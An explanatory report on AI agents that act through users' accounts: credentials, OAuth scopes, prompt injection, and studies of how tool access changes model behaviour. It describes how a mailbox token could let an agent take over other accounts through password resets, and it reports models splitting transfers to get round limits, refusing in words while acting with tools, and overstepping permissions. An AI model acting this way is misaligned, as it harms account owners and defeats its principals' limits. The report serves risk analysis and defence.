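# From disconnected AI to agents with account credentials: how the stakes of misuse changed

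## What did it mean to keep an AI system disconnected, and how did that change?

People used to picture a safe AI system as one that could only produce text, or one that ran cut off from other machines. If such a system produced a bad instruction, a person still had to carry it out. An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools to take actions and respond to their results. Since 2025 the large AI companies have sold agents to the general public, and by late 2026 many of these agents work through people's own accounts for email, shopping, code hosting and accounting software. To use an account, an agent needs a credential, which is anything that proves to a service that a request may go ahead in the account's name, such as a password, a key or a session cookie. An agent with credentials can carry out a bad instruction through the account without a person doing it.

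A language model only produces text, but some of that text can be a tool call, a structured request that the surrounding software carries out. Suppose someone wants to use a model to answer a colleague's email. The software gives the model the message and a list of available tools. The model writes a request that names the email tool, a recipient and a body. The software attaches the account's credential, passes the request to the mail service, and returns the result (a confirmation or an error) to the model, which then writes its next step. Without the email tool, the same model can still draft the same reply, but somebody has to paste it into a mail program and send it. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) similarly distinguishes chatbots, which answer questions and retrieve information, from agents, which also act. Whether an AI system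 can act therefore depends at least as much on the software and permissions around the model as on the model itself.

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system, whether or not the system belongs to them. A fraudster who has an agent send fake invoices from the fraudster's own mailbox is misusing it. So is an outsider who hijacks somebody else's agent, usually through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content the agent reads. An email with hidden instructions might, for example, make the agent forward private messages to the attacker. Overreach involves no attacker. The agent uses access it was given to do something the owner never meant, such as deleting a year of receipts when asked to tidy an inbox. These cases need defences in different places, because asking for the owner's approval may stop a hijacked or overreaching agent but does nothing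 when the owner is the fraudster.

### Five arrangements

People say "disconnected" of three quite different conditions, and "connected" of two more.

- An air-gapped system has no network connection to anything outside. Data goes in and out on physical media that somebody carries. This is slow, and it is not perfectly safe either: the Stuxnet worm, which came to light in 2010, reached the isolated control systems of an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, most likely on a USB stick.
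- A sandboxed system runs in a restricted computing environment, meant to keep a program's actions from affecting anything outside it. Sandboxes sometimes fail, and they need not be offline. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card*, for instance, lists a terminal with "limited network access" among the agent's parts.
- A public chatbot that only returns text runs on an internet-connected server and answers whoever writes to it. Its output goes to a screen and stops there.
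- A model that browses without signing in can open the pages that any stranger could open. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, a help page, described such a product in July 2026: the browser did not accept credentials, and a task stopped if the site required a sign-in or a payment. It could still fill in public forms, for example to ask businesses for quotes, so "browsing" did not quite mean "read-only".
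- An agent that acts through accounts can do what the account holder can do, within whatever limits the owner and the service have set.

The chatbots most people know were never air-gapped, although people often say that AI used to be. ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022 as a website, running on OpenAI servers that were connected to the internet. At first it had no browser, tools or accounts, so it could not look anything up or take actions. Users could make up for that by copying and pasting text between ChatGPT and other programs.

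Some systems combine these arrangements. Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, is both sandboxed and signed in to its owner's accounts. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, each person's agent runs on its own virtual machine in the cloud, where no one else's agent can reach it, and that machine stores the credentials for every service the person connects. The sandbox protects other users, but it cannot by itself protect a mailbox that the owner has chosen to connect. OpenAI's July 2026 cloud browser combined the arrangements differently. The browser was not signed in to any accounts, but ChatGPT could take a tracking number from a connected email account and look it up on a public page.

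### The older case for confinement

Computer scientists worried about confinement long before they worried about AI. Butler Lampson described the "confinement problem" in a short 1973 note. A customer gives data to a service program that somebody else wrote and needs to be sure that the program cannot leak it. Lampson noted that the program could write the data to a file, send it in a message, encode it in the bill for the service, or vary how heavily it loads the machine so that another program can read the pattern. Total isolation, under which the confined program may call no other program, would prevent such leaks, but Lampson called this rule impractical.

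Proposals for an "AI box" apply isolation to a system that might itself be the adversary. Developers would run it on isolated hardware with narrow input and output channels, so that it could solve problems without access to anything else. *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, analyses an "oracle", a boxed system that only answers questions. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell argued that if superintelligence were only a decade away, developers should build an oracle with no internet access rather than a general-purpose agent. Others doubted that any box could contain such a system. Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that a mind thinking a million times faster than its keepers could sooner or later give them advice that would incidentally free it.

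The weakness that mattered commercially was that a confined system is less useful, slightly so for answering questions and much more so for running errands. A text-only chatbot was roughly an oracle without the isolated hardware, and its makers soon ran into the limits of that design. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) explains that the company built the new product partly because its earlier research tool could not interact with websites or reach content behind a login. A good deal of the literature on boxing AI concerned the worry that a clever AI would talk its gatekeeper into letting it out, but vendors ended the confinement themselves by gradually adding features that gave their systems outside access.

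### From reading the web to acting on it

WebGPT, which OpenAI published in December 2021, was a version of the language model GPT-3 that answered questions using a text-based browser. It could search Bing, follow links, scroll and quote passages, but it had no command for filling in forms. The researchers noted that even following links can have side effects. They judged that the model was nowhere near capable enough to exploit them, but expected the risk to grow as models became more capable.

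Plugins for ChatGPT followed in March 2023. A plugin gave the model a description of another company's interface, so that ChatGPT could search for flights on Expedia, fill a grocery basket at Instacart or, through the automation service Zapier, reach a user's Gmail. OpenAI warned that plugins might take harmful or unintended actions and might help people defraud others. Its testers had found that plugins without safeguards could be used for prompt injection and to send fraudulent email. OpenAI limited its own browsing plugin to retrieving pages, so it could not submit forms.

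Unlike plugins, computer use did not need another company's cooperation. Anthropic released it as a beta in October 2024. The model received screenshots and returned mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, so it could try to use any program that a person can operate on a screen. At release, it completed only 14.9% of the everyday computer tasks in the OSWorld test using screenshots alone, and Anthropic called the feature cumbersome and error-prone. The company's documentation told developers to run it in a virtual machine with minimal privileges and to keep account logins away from the model. A month later, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside data and services. Developers could now build a connection once and use it with every model that supported the standard. Anthropic presented these connections as secure and said little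 about their risks. ChatGPT later adopted MCP too, and users can build custom connectors on it, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry.

Agents that operate a browser reached ordinary subscribers in 2025. OpenAI released one called Operator as a research preview in January and built it into ChatGPT in July as ChatGPT agent. OpenAI described this as the first time users could ask ChatGPT to take actions on the web. Plugins had already let ChatGPT send requests to outside services, but this was the first time it could operate websites the way a person does. The new agent had a browser, a terminal and read-only "connectors" to apps such as Gmail and GitHub. ChatGPT could summarise an inbox through a connector, but before it could act on a site, the user had to take over the browser and log in.

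OpenAI acknowledged that the agent's "overall risk profile is higher." It warned, for example, that text hidden in a web page might trick the agent into sharing private data from a connector or doing something harmful on a site where the user had logged in. The company trained the agent to ask permission before making a purchase and to refuse bank transfers, and it required users to watch while the agent sent an email.

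OpenClaw, which became popular in January 2026, came without a vendor's controls. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project. It is free, open-source software that runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, and can use any files, commands and accounts the user gives it access to. No company ran the service, so users had to decide which actions needed approval. The project's documentation warned that no setup is perfectly secure.

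The clearest example of the change is OpenAI's cloud browser, which could not sign in to any website in July 2026. OpenAI added a sign-in form on 25 August, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*. The revised version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a form that hides the user's password from the model. The browser then stays signed in until the session expires and keeps working after the user has closed the computer. The suggested tasks now include updating records in accounting software. Neither version of the help page mentions a more capable model, so as far as the documentation shows, the product moved from browsing to acting through accounts because OpenAI added a form and let the browser keep its sessions. OpenAI tests for prompt injection, phishing and unintended actions, but acknowledges that its safeguards "do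 not eliminate every risk".

The *Codex Chrome extension* lets Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, use a browser in which the person is already signed in to sites such as Gmail, Salesforce or a company's internal tools. OpenAI recommends a separate browser for public pages, one that does not use the person's Chrome profile.

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026. It can send email, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate on a person's behalf, and it keeps working after the person closes the app. Meta says that Muse checks with its owner before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, that a separate "Sentinel" agent must approve anything Muse sends to the internet, and that owners can choose whether Muse only reads their mail or may also send it. The announcement describes the protections at length but does not mention any remaining risk. In ABC News' *What to know about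 Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026), the security researcher Patrick Wardle warns that the access Muse needs could let malware already on a device "invisibly hijack" a user's digital life, and advises people not to install Muse.

OpenAI followed on 29 September with personal agents called dots. Each dot has its own computer in the cloud and can work around the clock, and since December it has been able to sign in to websites through a password manager. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a protected workspace, rules that users can set, and a separate check before a dot acts.

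As agents gained access to users' accounts, they also began working without the user present. In July 2025, a ChatGPT user had to watch the agent send an email. Fourteen months later, both companies were selling agents that work while the user is away and interrupt only for approval. Users therefore rely much more on the software to identify which actions need their approval.

### How many people, how many apps

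More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts in the first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), though setting up an account is not the same as connecting a mailbox to it. OpenAI first offered dots to subscribers to its expensive Pro plan. On 2 December, it made them available worldwide on the cheaper Plus plan and extended availability to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, according to its announcement *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. OpenAI also says that dots are on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise, whereas Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that the default takes effect on 13 January, after a free trial. The pool of possible users is large, since OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), but that number includes everyone who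 only chats.

A dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese edition of the launch post. Zapier was already advertising more than 5,000 when its ChatGPT plugin came out in 2023. The number of apps mattered less than whether a model could stay on track through a long task and whether people would let it try. Services can also refuse access. ABC News reports that Amazon has denied Muse access to its website and tells users that "unauthorized AI" violates its conditions of use.

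For any one person, the number of apps they have actually opened to the agent matters most, and it tends to grow. In *OpenAI's Dots*, Voorhees (2026) describes this growth as a user. A new dot starts with access only to its own Linux computer and asks for each additional tool when a task requires it. Voorhees found the requests natural and well paced, and grew comfortable with allowing more. With another click or two, the owner can let the dot use their Mac.

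## What is a credential, and how does an agent use one?

Each time the owner of a dot approves access to another app, the software around the model gains another credential. A password, a browser cookie and an access token can all open the same mailbox, but they differ in how much of it they open, how long they work, and how the owner can revoke access.

A service uses a credential for authentication, which establishes who is making a request, and for authorization, which determines what that person or program may do. When a junior bookkeeper logs in to the company's accounting system, her password authenticates her, and the system's authorization rules let her enter invoices but not pay them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates the two because each can fail without the other. For example, an agent can present a valid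 token and still do something that nobody delegated to it.

That gap is wider for agents than for ordinary software. In a mail program, the person who wants a message sent also presses the button. Surapani and colleagues point out that with an agent, the user who asked for the task, the model that chooses the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be separate.

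### Five kinds of credential

| Credential | Who issues it | How long it lasts | How narrow it can be | How to cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password | The user chooses it and the service accepts it | Until someone changes it | Normally opens the whole account | Change it |
| Session cookie | The website, after a successful sign-in | Minutes to months, as the website decides | Usually as wide as the account | Sign out, or end the session in the account's security settings |
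| API key | The service, at a developer's request | Often until someone deletes it | Varies from one project or action to a whole account | Delete the key |
| OAuth token | The service, after the user or an administrator consents | Often about an hour for an access token, much longer for a refresh token | As narrow as the scopes on offer | Disconnect the app |
| Service account | An organisation's administrator | Until an administrator removes it | As narrow as the role it gets | Disable the account or delete its keys |

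The crudest way to let a program into an account is to give it the password, and for years this was also the usual way. A website that wanted to import someone's contacts would ask for their webmail password. A draft of the OAuth standard from the IETF, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, lists problems with this practice. The owner could not shut out one company without changing the password, which shut out all of them, and a break-in at any one company exposed everything the password protected.

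A session cookie saves the user from typing the password at every click. After a successful sign-in, the website gives the browser a string, and the browser sends it back with each later request. Notebookcheck notes that this cookie opens the account without the password or the second factor. The site has already checked both and now checks only the cookie. OpenAI's *Cookie policy* lists a user authentication cookie that lasts 10 minutes, and cookies for other purposes that last 30 days or two years. Some services let the owner end a session remotely. OpenAI's *Managing active sessions in ChatGPT* describes a page that shows each session's device, approximate location and sign-in time, and lets the user log out of one session or all of them.

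API keys are credentials for programs. An API, or application programming interface, is the part of a service that receives requests from other software, and a key is a long string that the software sends with each request. Developers tend to put keys in configuration files and forget about them. A key with no expiry date keeps working after the project that needed it has ended.

A service account is an identity that belongs to a program instead of a person. The credential is the key or token the program uses to prove that identity. Companies use these accounts when a program has to work across many people's files. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes such an arrangement for ChatGPT in the workplace. An administrator supplies privileged credentials, which OpenAI's software uses to index the company's documents. The software also copies each file's permissions, and refreshes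 them every hour, so that employees can find only what they were already allowed to open.

This is convenient because no employee has to connect anything, but it changes which system enforces each employee's permissions. When an employee connects her own account, the document service refuses requests for files she may not open. With the administrator's credential, the service will return far more than any one employee may read, so OpenAI's software has to do the filtering.

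### From consent to tool call

OAuth replaced the shared password with a token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lets an outside application obtain "limited access" to a service, usually after the account's owner has approved. For example, a shop owner could let an AI assistant answer suppliers' emails from her mailbox without sharing her password.

1. The assistant's software sends her browser to the mail service's own website, together with a list of the scopes it wants. Here the scopes are reading mail and sending it.
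2. She signs in on that website, so her password goes to the mail service alone. The service shows her the requested scopes, and she approves them.
3. The mail service sends her browser back with a one-time code, which the software exchanges for two tokens. The access token goes along with each request and soon expires. The refresh token lets the software fetch a new access token without asking her again.
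4. The software encrypts the tokens and stores them where the model cannot read them.
5. A week later, she asks the assistant to tell a supplier that the invoice is on its way. The model writes a tool call with the name of the email tool, the supplier's address and the text of the message.
6. The software attaches her access token to the request and passes it to the mail service.
7. The mail service checks that the token is genuine, that it has not expired and that its scope covers sending. Then it sends the message.

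The last check does not cover the reason for the request. The mail service receives the same request whether the shop owner asked for the message, the model misunderstood her, or the supplier's email contained hidden instructions. In the last case, the assistant is a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it for someone else. For Surapani and colleagues, a valid credential therefore leaves open the main question of whether the right person authorised this particular action for this task.

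Software makers can add a check between the model's tool call and the service. OpenAI designed ChatGPT to ask for the user's confirmation before it changes anything through a custom app that a company has connected over MCP. If the app's permissions have changed, the software stops and signs in again instead of silently retrying. These checks are useful, but they run in OpenAI's software, and the outside service would accept the same request with the same token from software that didn't ask for confirmation.

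OpenAI also keeps tokens out of the text the model receives, so an attacker who manipulates the model has little chance of getting it to reveal one. Its coding agent, Codex, can follow the same principle on a developer's machine. In the configuration OpenAI describes for its own staff, Codex keeps its OAuth credentials in the operating system's keyring, a protected store for secrets.

Scopes are broader than the instructions people give. The shop owner had one supplier and one invoice in mind, but Gmail's permission for sending mail covers any message to anybody. She could tell the assistant to write only to suppliers, and a well-behaved assistant would comply, but the token would still allow mail to anyone because her rule exists only in the conversation or the assistant's settings.

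Users often cannot choose which of the available scopes to grant. According to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*, a person who connects Google apps must approve every permission that ChatGPT requests for each app they connect. They can see what they are agreeing to on the consent screen, and they can grant less access by connecting fewer apps, for example the calendar without the mailbox.

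Disconnecting the app stops future access through that account, though a connection set up by a workplace administrator may stay active. What the agent has already read can remain in old conversations, saved files and memories until the user deletes them separately. A cancelled access token can also keep working until it expires, because some services check tokens without consulting a central list. This is a major reason access tokens are short-lived.

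### How a dot signs in

Many websites offer no OAuth connection for the task at hand, so an agent has to use the sign-in page as a person would. Dots can do this with logins saved in ChatGPT's own password manager, 1Password or the password manager on the owner's phone, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), which is compiled from OpenAI's help pages. This works on "supported websites", but OpenAI has not published a list of them.

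In one example from OpenAI's announcement, a dot notices that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the owner agrees. Suppose the shop requires a sign-in first. The dot opens the shop's page in its cloud browser and asks to log in. The owner picks the saved login in 1Password, checks the website address and approves. The password goes into the page, and the shop's site accepts it and gives the cloud browser a session cookie that keeps the dot signed in.

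OpenAI says that the 1Password password is not shown to the model. The help pages do not explain how, but 1Password has published a detailed account of its similar product for Anthropic's assistant Claude, which works in a browser on the user's own Mac. Claude requests a login and can give a short reason. The user approves the request in the 1Password app, and Claude stops reading the page while 1Password's browser extension fills in and submits the form. If the sign-in fails, the extension clears the fields before Claude resumes reading the page. Claude receives only the saved login's title, username and associated websites, and whether the attempt succeeded.

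None of this covers a password that the owner types into the chat or leaves in a document. OpenAI tells people never to paste passwords into the conversation.

The owner approves the login once, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires, at a time the shop sets. To end the session sooner, according to Xcelcor, the owner can open the cloud browser's settings and clear the cookies for that site. Ending the session from the shop's own security page, if it has one, is more thorough because it makes every copy of the cookies useless, including any outside the browser.

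### What hiding the password leaves open

A model that cannot see a password cannot reveal it in an answer or a message to a stranger, even if someone tries to trick it. This especially helps people who use one password on several sites. But the password is needed only to sign in. After that, the browser automatically attaches the session cookie to every request, so the model can use the account just by choosing what to click.

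An agent that signs in to get a refund can do most of what the owner could do in the same browser window. It could read years of orders, change the delivery address or buy another television with the saved card. 1Password openly says that it vouches for how a login is kept, approved and entered, but not for anything the agent does after signing in. It leaves that behaviour to the safeguards of whichever company makes the agent.

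OpenAI has such safeguards. A dot should ask before making a payment or a booking, and its owner has to take over for the most sensitive steps, such as changing a password or transferring money. These rules are part of OpenAI's product. The shop's cookie doesn't limit the dot to refunds, so if the rules fail, the shop will probably accept the order.

Hiding the password does restrict a signed-in agent when a website asks for the password again, as some do before they change an email address or show a full card number. An agent that has only the cookie must then go back to the owner. Many shops ask for nothing more once a customer is signed in, so hiding the password doesn't help there.

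A browser session generally gives an agent more access than an OAuth token for the same account. If a token's scope only covers reading the calendar, the service will refuse a request to delete a file. A session cookie from the same provider would usually allow both. In its safety advice for the cloud browser, OpenAI tells users to prefer a connected app or plugin when one can do the task directly. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but the narrower credential is a good reason to follow this advice.

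### How far a mailbox token reaches

A credential's reach is everything its holder can read, change or open with it, either directly or through other accounts. A mailbox credential can give much more access through other accounts than it gives directly, and the names of its scopes barely indicate this.

Google offers one Gmail scope for reading mail and another for sending it. An agent with a read-only token can search every message and attachment in the account, which for many people include contracts, medical letters and a passport scan. It cannot send or delete messages, or even mark one as read. If the model writes a tool call to send something, Gmail rejects it.

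Adding the scope for sending lets the agent write as the owner. The messages come from the owner's real address, so mail services' checks for forged senders will not flag them. An agent that can read as well as send can also continue an existing conversation with the right names, amounts and tone. Most people would hesitate more to approve "send email on your behalf" than "view your messages".

An agent that can only read a mailbox can still use it to get into the owner's other accounts. Suppose an agent has a read-only mailbox token and a browser that is not signed in anywhere. It goes to an online shop, clicks "forgot password" and enters the owner's email address. The shop emails a reset link to that address. The agent reads the message through its token, opens the link in the browser and chooses a new password. The shop's only way to authenticate the owner was to check that whoever made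 the request could read the mailbox. The agent now controls an account that nobody connected it to. A password manager that hid the old password from the agent would not have prevented this, because the reset did not require that password.

The mailbox also shows the agent which accounts to try, because people keep receipts and welcome messages. Some services email a sign-in link or a six-digit code to anyone who asks, so the agent can skip the password reset. If the mailbox is the recovery address for a second mailbox, the agent may be able to reset that mailbox's password too, and then do the same for every account that depends on it.

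The scope for sending email adds little to this, though it helps where a company's support staff will restore an account after an exchange of emails. A scope for modifying the mailbox would matter more, because the agent could then delete the message saying "your password has changed". With a read-only token, that warning stays in the inbox, where the owner might notice it.

Several things can stop an agent from using a mailbox to reset an account's password. An agent that has only the mailbox will fail if a shop also requires a code from an authenticator app, or if a bank requires a face check or a card. An agent with a mail connector and no browser cannot open the reset link. OpenAI's rule that owners must change passwords themselves should stop a dot at the last step, but other software using the same token would have no such rule. Google also has a narrower scope that covers the headers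 and labels of messages but not their contents. An agent limited to that scope would be unable to read reset links, but it would also be unable to summarise the morning's mail.

If the owner disconnects the mailbox, the agent can no longer read its messages, but it keeps any access to other accounts that it gained through the mailbox. The shop's new password still works, and so does any session the agent opened with it. The owner has to work out which accounts were affected and recover each one separately.

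## What harm can an agent with credentials do that a text-only model cannot?

The same AI model can run in a plain chat window or as an agent with credentials for a company's bank account, files and mailbox. Any harm that only the agent can do comes from that access.

The table traces three harms from the model's output to the damage. A dishonest employee wants to pay a fake invoice in the first case and take the customer list in the second. In the third, an employee who means no harm wants help clearing out old files.

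| Harm | Step | With a text-only model | With an agent that has credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payment | Write a convincing invoice | Model | Agent |
| | Enter the payee and the amount at the bank | Person | Agent |
| | Approve the payment | Person | Agent, unless the bank wants a code or a second approver |
| | Collect the money at the other end | Person | Usually still a person |
| Data theft | Find and open the files | Person | Agent |
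| | Pick out the valuable records | Model, after a person pastes the files in | Agent |
| | Send them outside the company | Person | Agent, if any of its tools can send or upload |
| | Sell or use them | Person | Usually still a person |
| Mass deletion | List the files to delete | Model, from file names that a person pastes in | Agent |
| | Delete them and dismiss any warning | Person | Agent |
| | Delete the backups | Person | Agent, if its credential covers them |

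A person using a text-only model still has to carry out every action that touches an account, whereas an agent with credentials can do all of the work inside a company. Fraud and data theft still require someone to collect the money or use the stolen data. But the damage from a deletion is complete once the files and backups are gone, so an agent can cause it through a misunderstanding, without anyone else's involvement.

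*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, cites cases in which criminals manipulated agents into leaking sensitive information or transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also cites cases in which agents mistakenly deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records.

### The person in the middle

A bookkeeper who types a supplier's new account number into the bank's website may remember that this supplier has used the same bank for ten years. This accidental safeguard missed plenty of fake invoices long before AI, but it gave someone a chance to stop each payment. With an agent, people get that chance only if the software asks for approval, and many eventually turn the requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of its coding agent, Claude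 Code, let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they are still watching. But they may interrupt only after they see something go wrong, which can be too late for a payment.

An agent can also repeat an action as fast as the service will accept it. If it misreads the refund rules, it could process four hundred orders incorrectly in an hour, whereas a clerk who made the same mistake would probably be corrected after a few refunds. Many agents run on the same underlying models, as Stein points out, so a flaw in one widely used model can show up in every agent that runs on it.

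How much an agent's ability to act matters depends on whether somebody can undo the result. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) contrasts irreversible actions, such as executing a trade, deleting a database or sending an email to an outsider, with reversible ones, such as drafting an email or flagging a database entry. A text-only model can only produce drafts, which a person can discard.

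In a sample of about a million tool calls from Anthropic's customers, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard. These figures are somewhat less reassuring because Anthropic's own model made the classifications, nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and the data predate the personal agents that now work in people's mailboxes.

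An agent with credentials acts under its owner's name. If it pays an invoice through a bookkeeper's account, the bank's log may contain no sign that software made the choice. Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, reports figures from Arkose Labs, which sells bot detection. Arkose judged most AI agent sessions to be legitimate, but in 97.7% of those the agent did not verifiably identify itself or the person behind it. In an Arkose survey of 300 business leaders, only 26% were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident. Arkose has a commercial interest in these findings, but the bank may well be unable to tell whether a bad payment came from a hijacked agent or a dishonest bookkeeper.

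The harm can also fall on people who never gave the agent anything. A mailbox contains other people's messages, and a company's files describe its customers. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) describes a case at Cline, a coding tool with millions of users. An agent whose only job was to sort incoming reports shared credentials with the system that publishes new releases. After an attacker compromised the agent through prompt injection, an unauthorized version of the software was released. Most users had presumably never heard of the agent, though their safety depended on its credentials.

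### Capabilities and affordances

Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, offer a vocabulary for separating the model from its access. A system's affordances are the resources and opportunities for influencing the world that its surroundings give it, such as an internet connection, a tool or a credential. They then distinguish three senses of "capability":

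- Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any affordances at all.
- Contextual capabilities are what it can do right now, with the affordances it has. A model that could browse the web perfectly well is not contextually capable of browsing if it has no connection.
- Reachable capabilities also include whatever the system could do after obtaining further affordances from where it stands. Their example is GPT-4, which might fail to add two six-digit numbers by itself but could browse to an online calculator.

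In these terms, the chat window and the company agent have the same absolute capabilities. A bank credential adds payments to the agent's contextual capabilities. A mailbox token that lets the agent reset a shop password adds the shop account to its reachable capabilities, even though no consent screen listed the shop. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that a developer should submit to an audit before expanding a system's affordances, even if the model stays the same.

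*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) defines the terms differently. It counts running code and altering an agent's permissions as capabilities, and the components and design of the system as affordances, so giving an agent a code tool makes it "more capable." People who argue about whether access or capability matters more are sometimes only defining the words differently, so the rest of this section uses Sharkey and colleagues' definitions.

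A system's propensities are what it tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. A chatbot that could write something harmful but usually declines has a propensity to refuse.

### Does a model behave the same way once it can act?

The comparison so far has assumed that a model makes the same choices with and without tools. Several experiments suggest that it often doesn't.

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, built a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a rule against splitting larger sums to get round it. They gave two open models the same requests and rules, with and without a payment tool. In one example, a model was asked to transfer $2,000 for an internal correction. It declined and cited the limit when it had no tool, but when it had the tool, it announced two separate transfers of $1,000 and made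 them. In a version of the bank that blocked forbidden payments, it tried to send the whole $2,000 at once.

Llama 3.1, the larger of the two models, never recommended a violation in text. With the tool, it broke the rules or tried to in 63% of plain requests and 85% of ambiguously worded ones. Mistral 7B's violation rate was 0% on plain requests and 76% on ambiguous ones. Oddly, Llama's lowest rate was 12%, on requests that described an emergency. Both models are old, and the money was imaginary. A text-only model also can't make a transfer, so the experiment compares what a model recommends with what it does. A company that tested a chatbot and now plans to connect it to a bank still needs that comparison.

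A broader test supports the same conclusion. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models harmful requests, first as conversation and then with the relevant tools and an instruction to carry out the request. Refusal rates fell in every model, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B went from refusing 94% of the requests to refusing just under 10%. Part of the drop comes from the instruction to act, but showing the models the tools while asking them to answer in words still lowered refusal rates by 6 to 39 points. Telling them they were agents, without showing them any tools, made little difference.

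Sometimes a model refuses a request in its reply while carrying it out with its tools. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) describes a model that replied that it must follow data protection protocols while it called tools to query and export the protected clinical data. The study found such cases in all six frontier models tested, and 219 cases remained under a system prompt that told the model to check its authority before using any tool. Most of the scenarios used tricks to get round a model's safety training, so the rate in ordinary work should be lower. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), a test with 2,304 prompts, the gap between refusals in chat and behaviour with tools reached 66% of the refused requests in some cases.

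Agents may take harmful actions because they fail to connect a warning on the screen with the button they are about to click. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. Without a step-by-step reasoning mode, the open-weight and flagship models carried out the harmful action in 71% to 92% of the tasks that required it. Adding one sentence about the hazard to the user's instruction reduced this to between 1% and 22%. A group of proprietary models rarely took the harmful action even without the added sentence, but they also left much of the harmless work undone.

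A credential can therefore change how a model tends to behave, usually for the worse in these tests, as well as expand what it can do. A good record of refusals in chat is thus weak evidence of how a model will behave as an agent. The size of the change varies so much between models that Llama's figures are not a reliable guide to the agents on sale today.

### Harms that credentials barely change

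Some of the most serious worries about AI hardly involve accounts. If a model can explain how to make a biological weapon, the danger lies in the explanation, and access to an email account would not make it more accurate. Sharkey and colleagues treat this danger as a matter of how widely a developer distributes the system. If the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can ask for the explanation, including people who would use it. They count distribution as an affordance, but it does not involve credentials, so revoking credentials would not reduce the danger. The remedies are instead refusals, filters and release in stages, first to trusted testers and then to the public.

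A model without credentials can write a deceptive article or a flattering message to a lonely person, and somebody can post it by hand. Credentials change how the text is delivered, but its persuasive power still comes from the model. An agent with a mailbox can send a different version to each of a thousand people, and recipients trust messages from a real colleague's address more than messages from a stranger.

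Writing malicious code also needs no account. A text-only model can write a program that steals passwords, and the person who asked for it can run it. Access matters again when an attack takes trial and error, because an agent with a terminal can by itself find the target, run the code, and try something else if it fails. Sharkey and colleagues note that a model with no particular skill at attacking computers might also gain some by reading an attack tool's manual, if somebody puts the manual in its instructions.

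Training a model to refuse requests for dangerous instructions does little to stop an agent from deleting the wrong folder. A company can reduce that risk by limiting its agents' permissions, but those limits do nothing about a stranger asking a public chatbot for dangerous instructions.

### Is access the decisive change?

People who study agents disagree about how much of the new danger comes from access. Lorica (2026), in *The model may not be your biggest risk*, argues that a mediocre model with broad permission to change things can be more dangerous than a stronger model with tightly restricted access. The table supports this, since a poor model with the credential can pay the fake invoice and the best model without it cannot. Access can also change overnight without any change to the model, as it did when OpenAI added a sign-in form to its cloud browser. The tools people install increasingly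 act as well as read. Stein tracked downloads of public tools built on MCP, the standard for connecting models to outside services, and found that the share of tools that change something rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads are a rough measure because they show what developers install, not what their agents then do.

If this view is right, serious incidents should mostly involve ordinary models with broad permissions, and harm should fall when owners narrow those permissions without changing the model. Models with equal access should also cause roughly equal harm.

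That last prediction fared poorly in the experiments of *Permitted but Unauthorized*, where competing agents had the technical permission to take an action that belonged to another agent's job. With permissions and tasks fixed, one model overstepped in all 52 of its episodes under one set of conditions. Two newer models, offered the same profitable step, never took it in 100 episodes. The conditions also mattered, since no agent overstepped when its instructions didn't list the other agent's action.

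Another reply is that agents' growing access is partly an effect of their growing capability. On this account, people give agents their accounts because models became good enough to be useful with them. Anthropic's first computer-use model failed most of the tasks in a standard test, and few people would have trusted it with their email, regardless of how the sign-in worked.

### Or are these old weaknesses with a new user?

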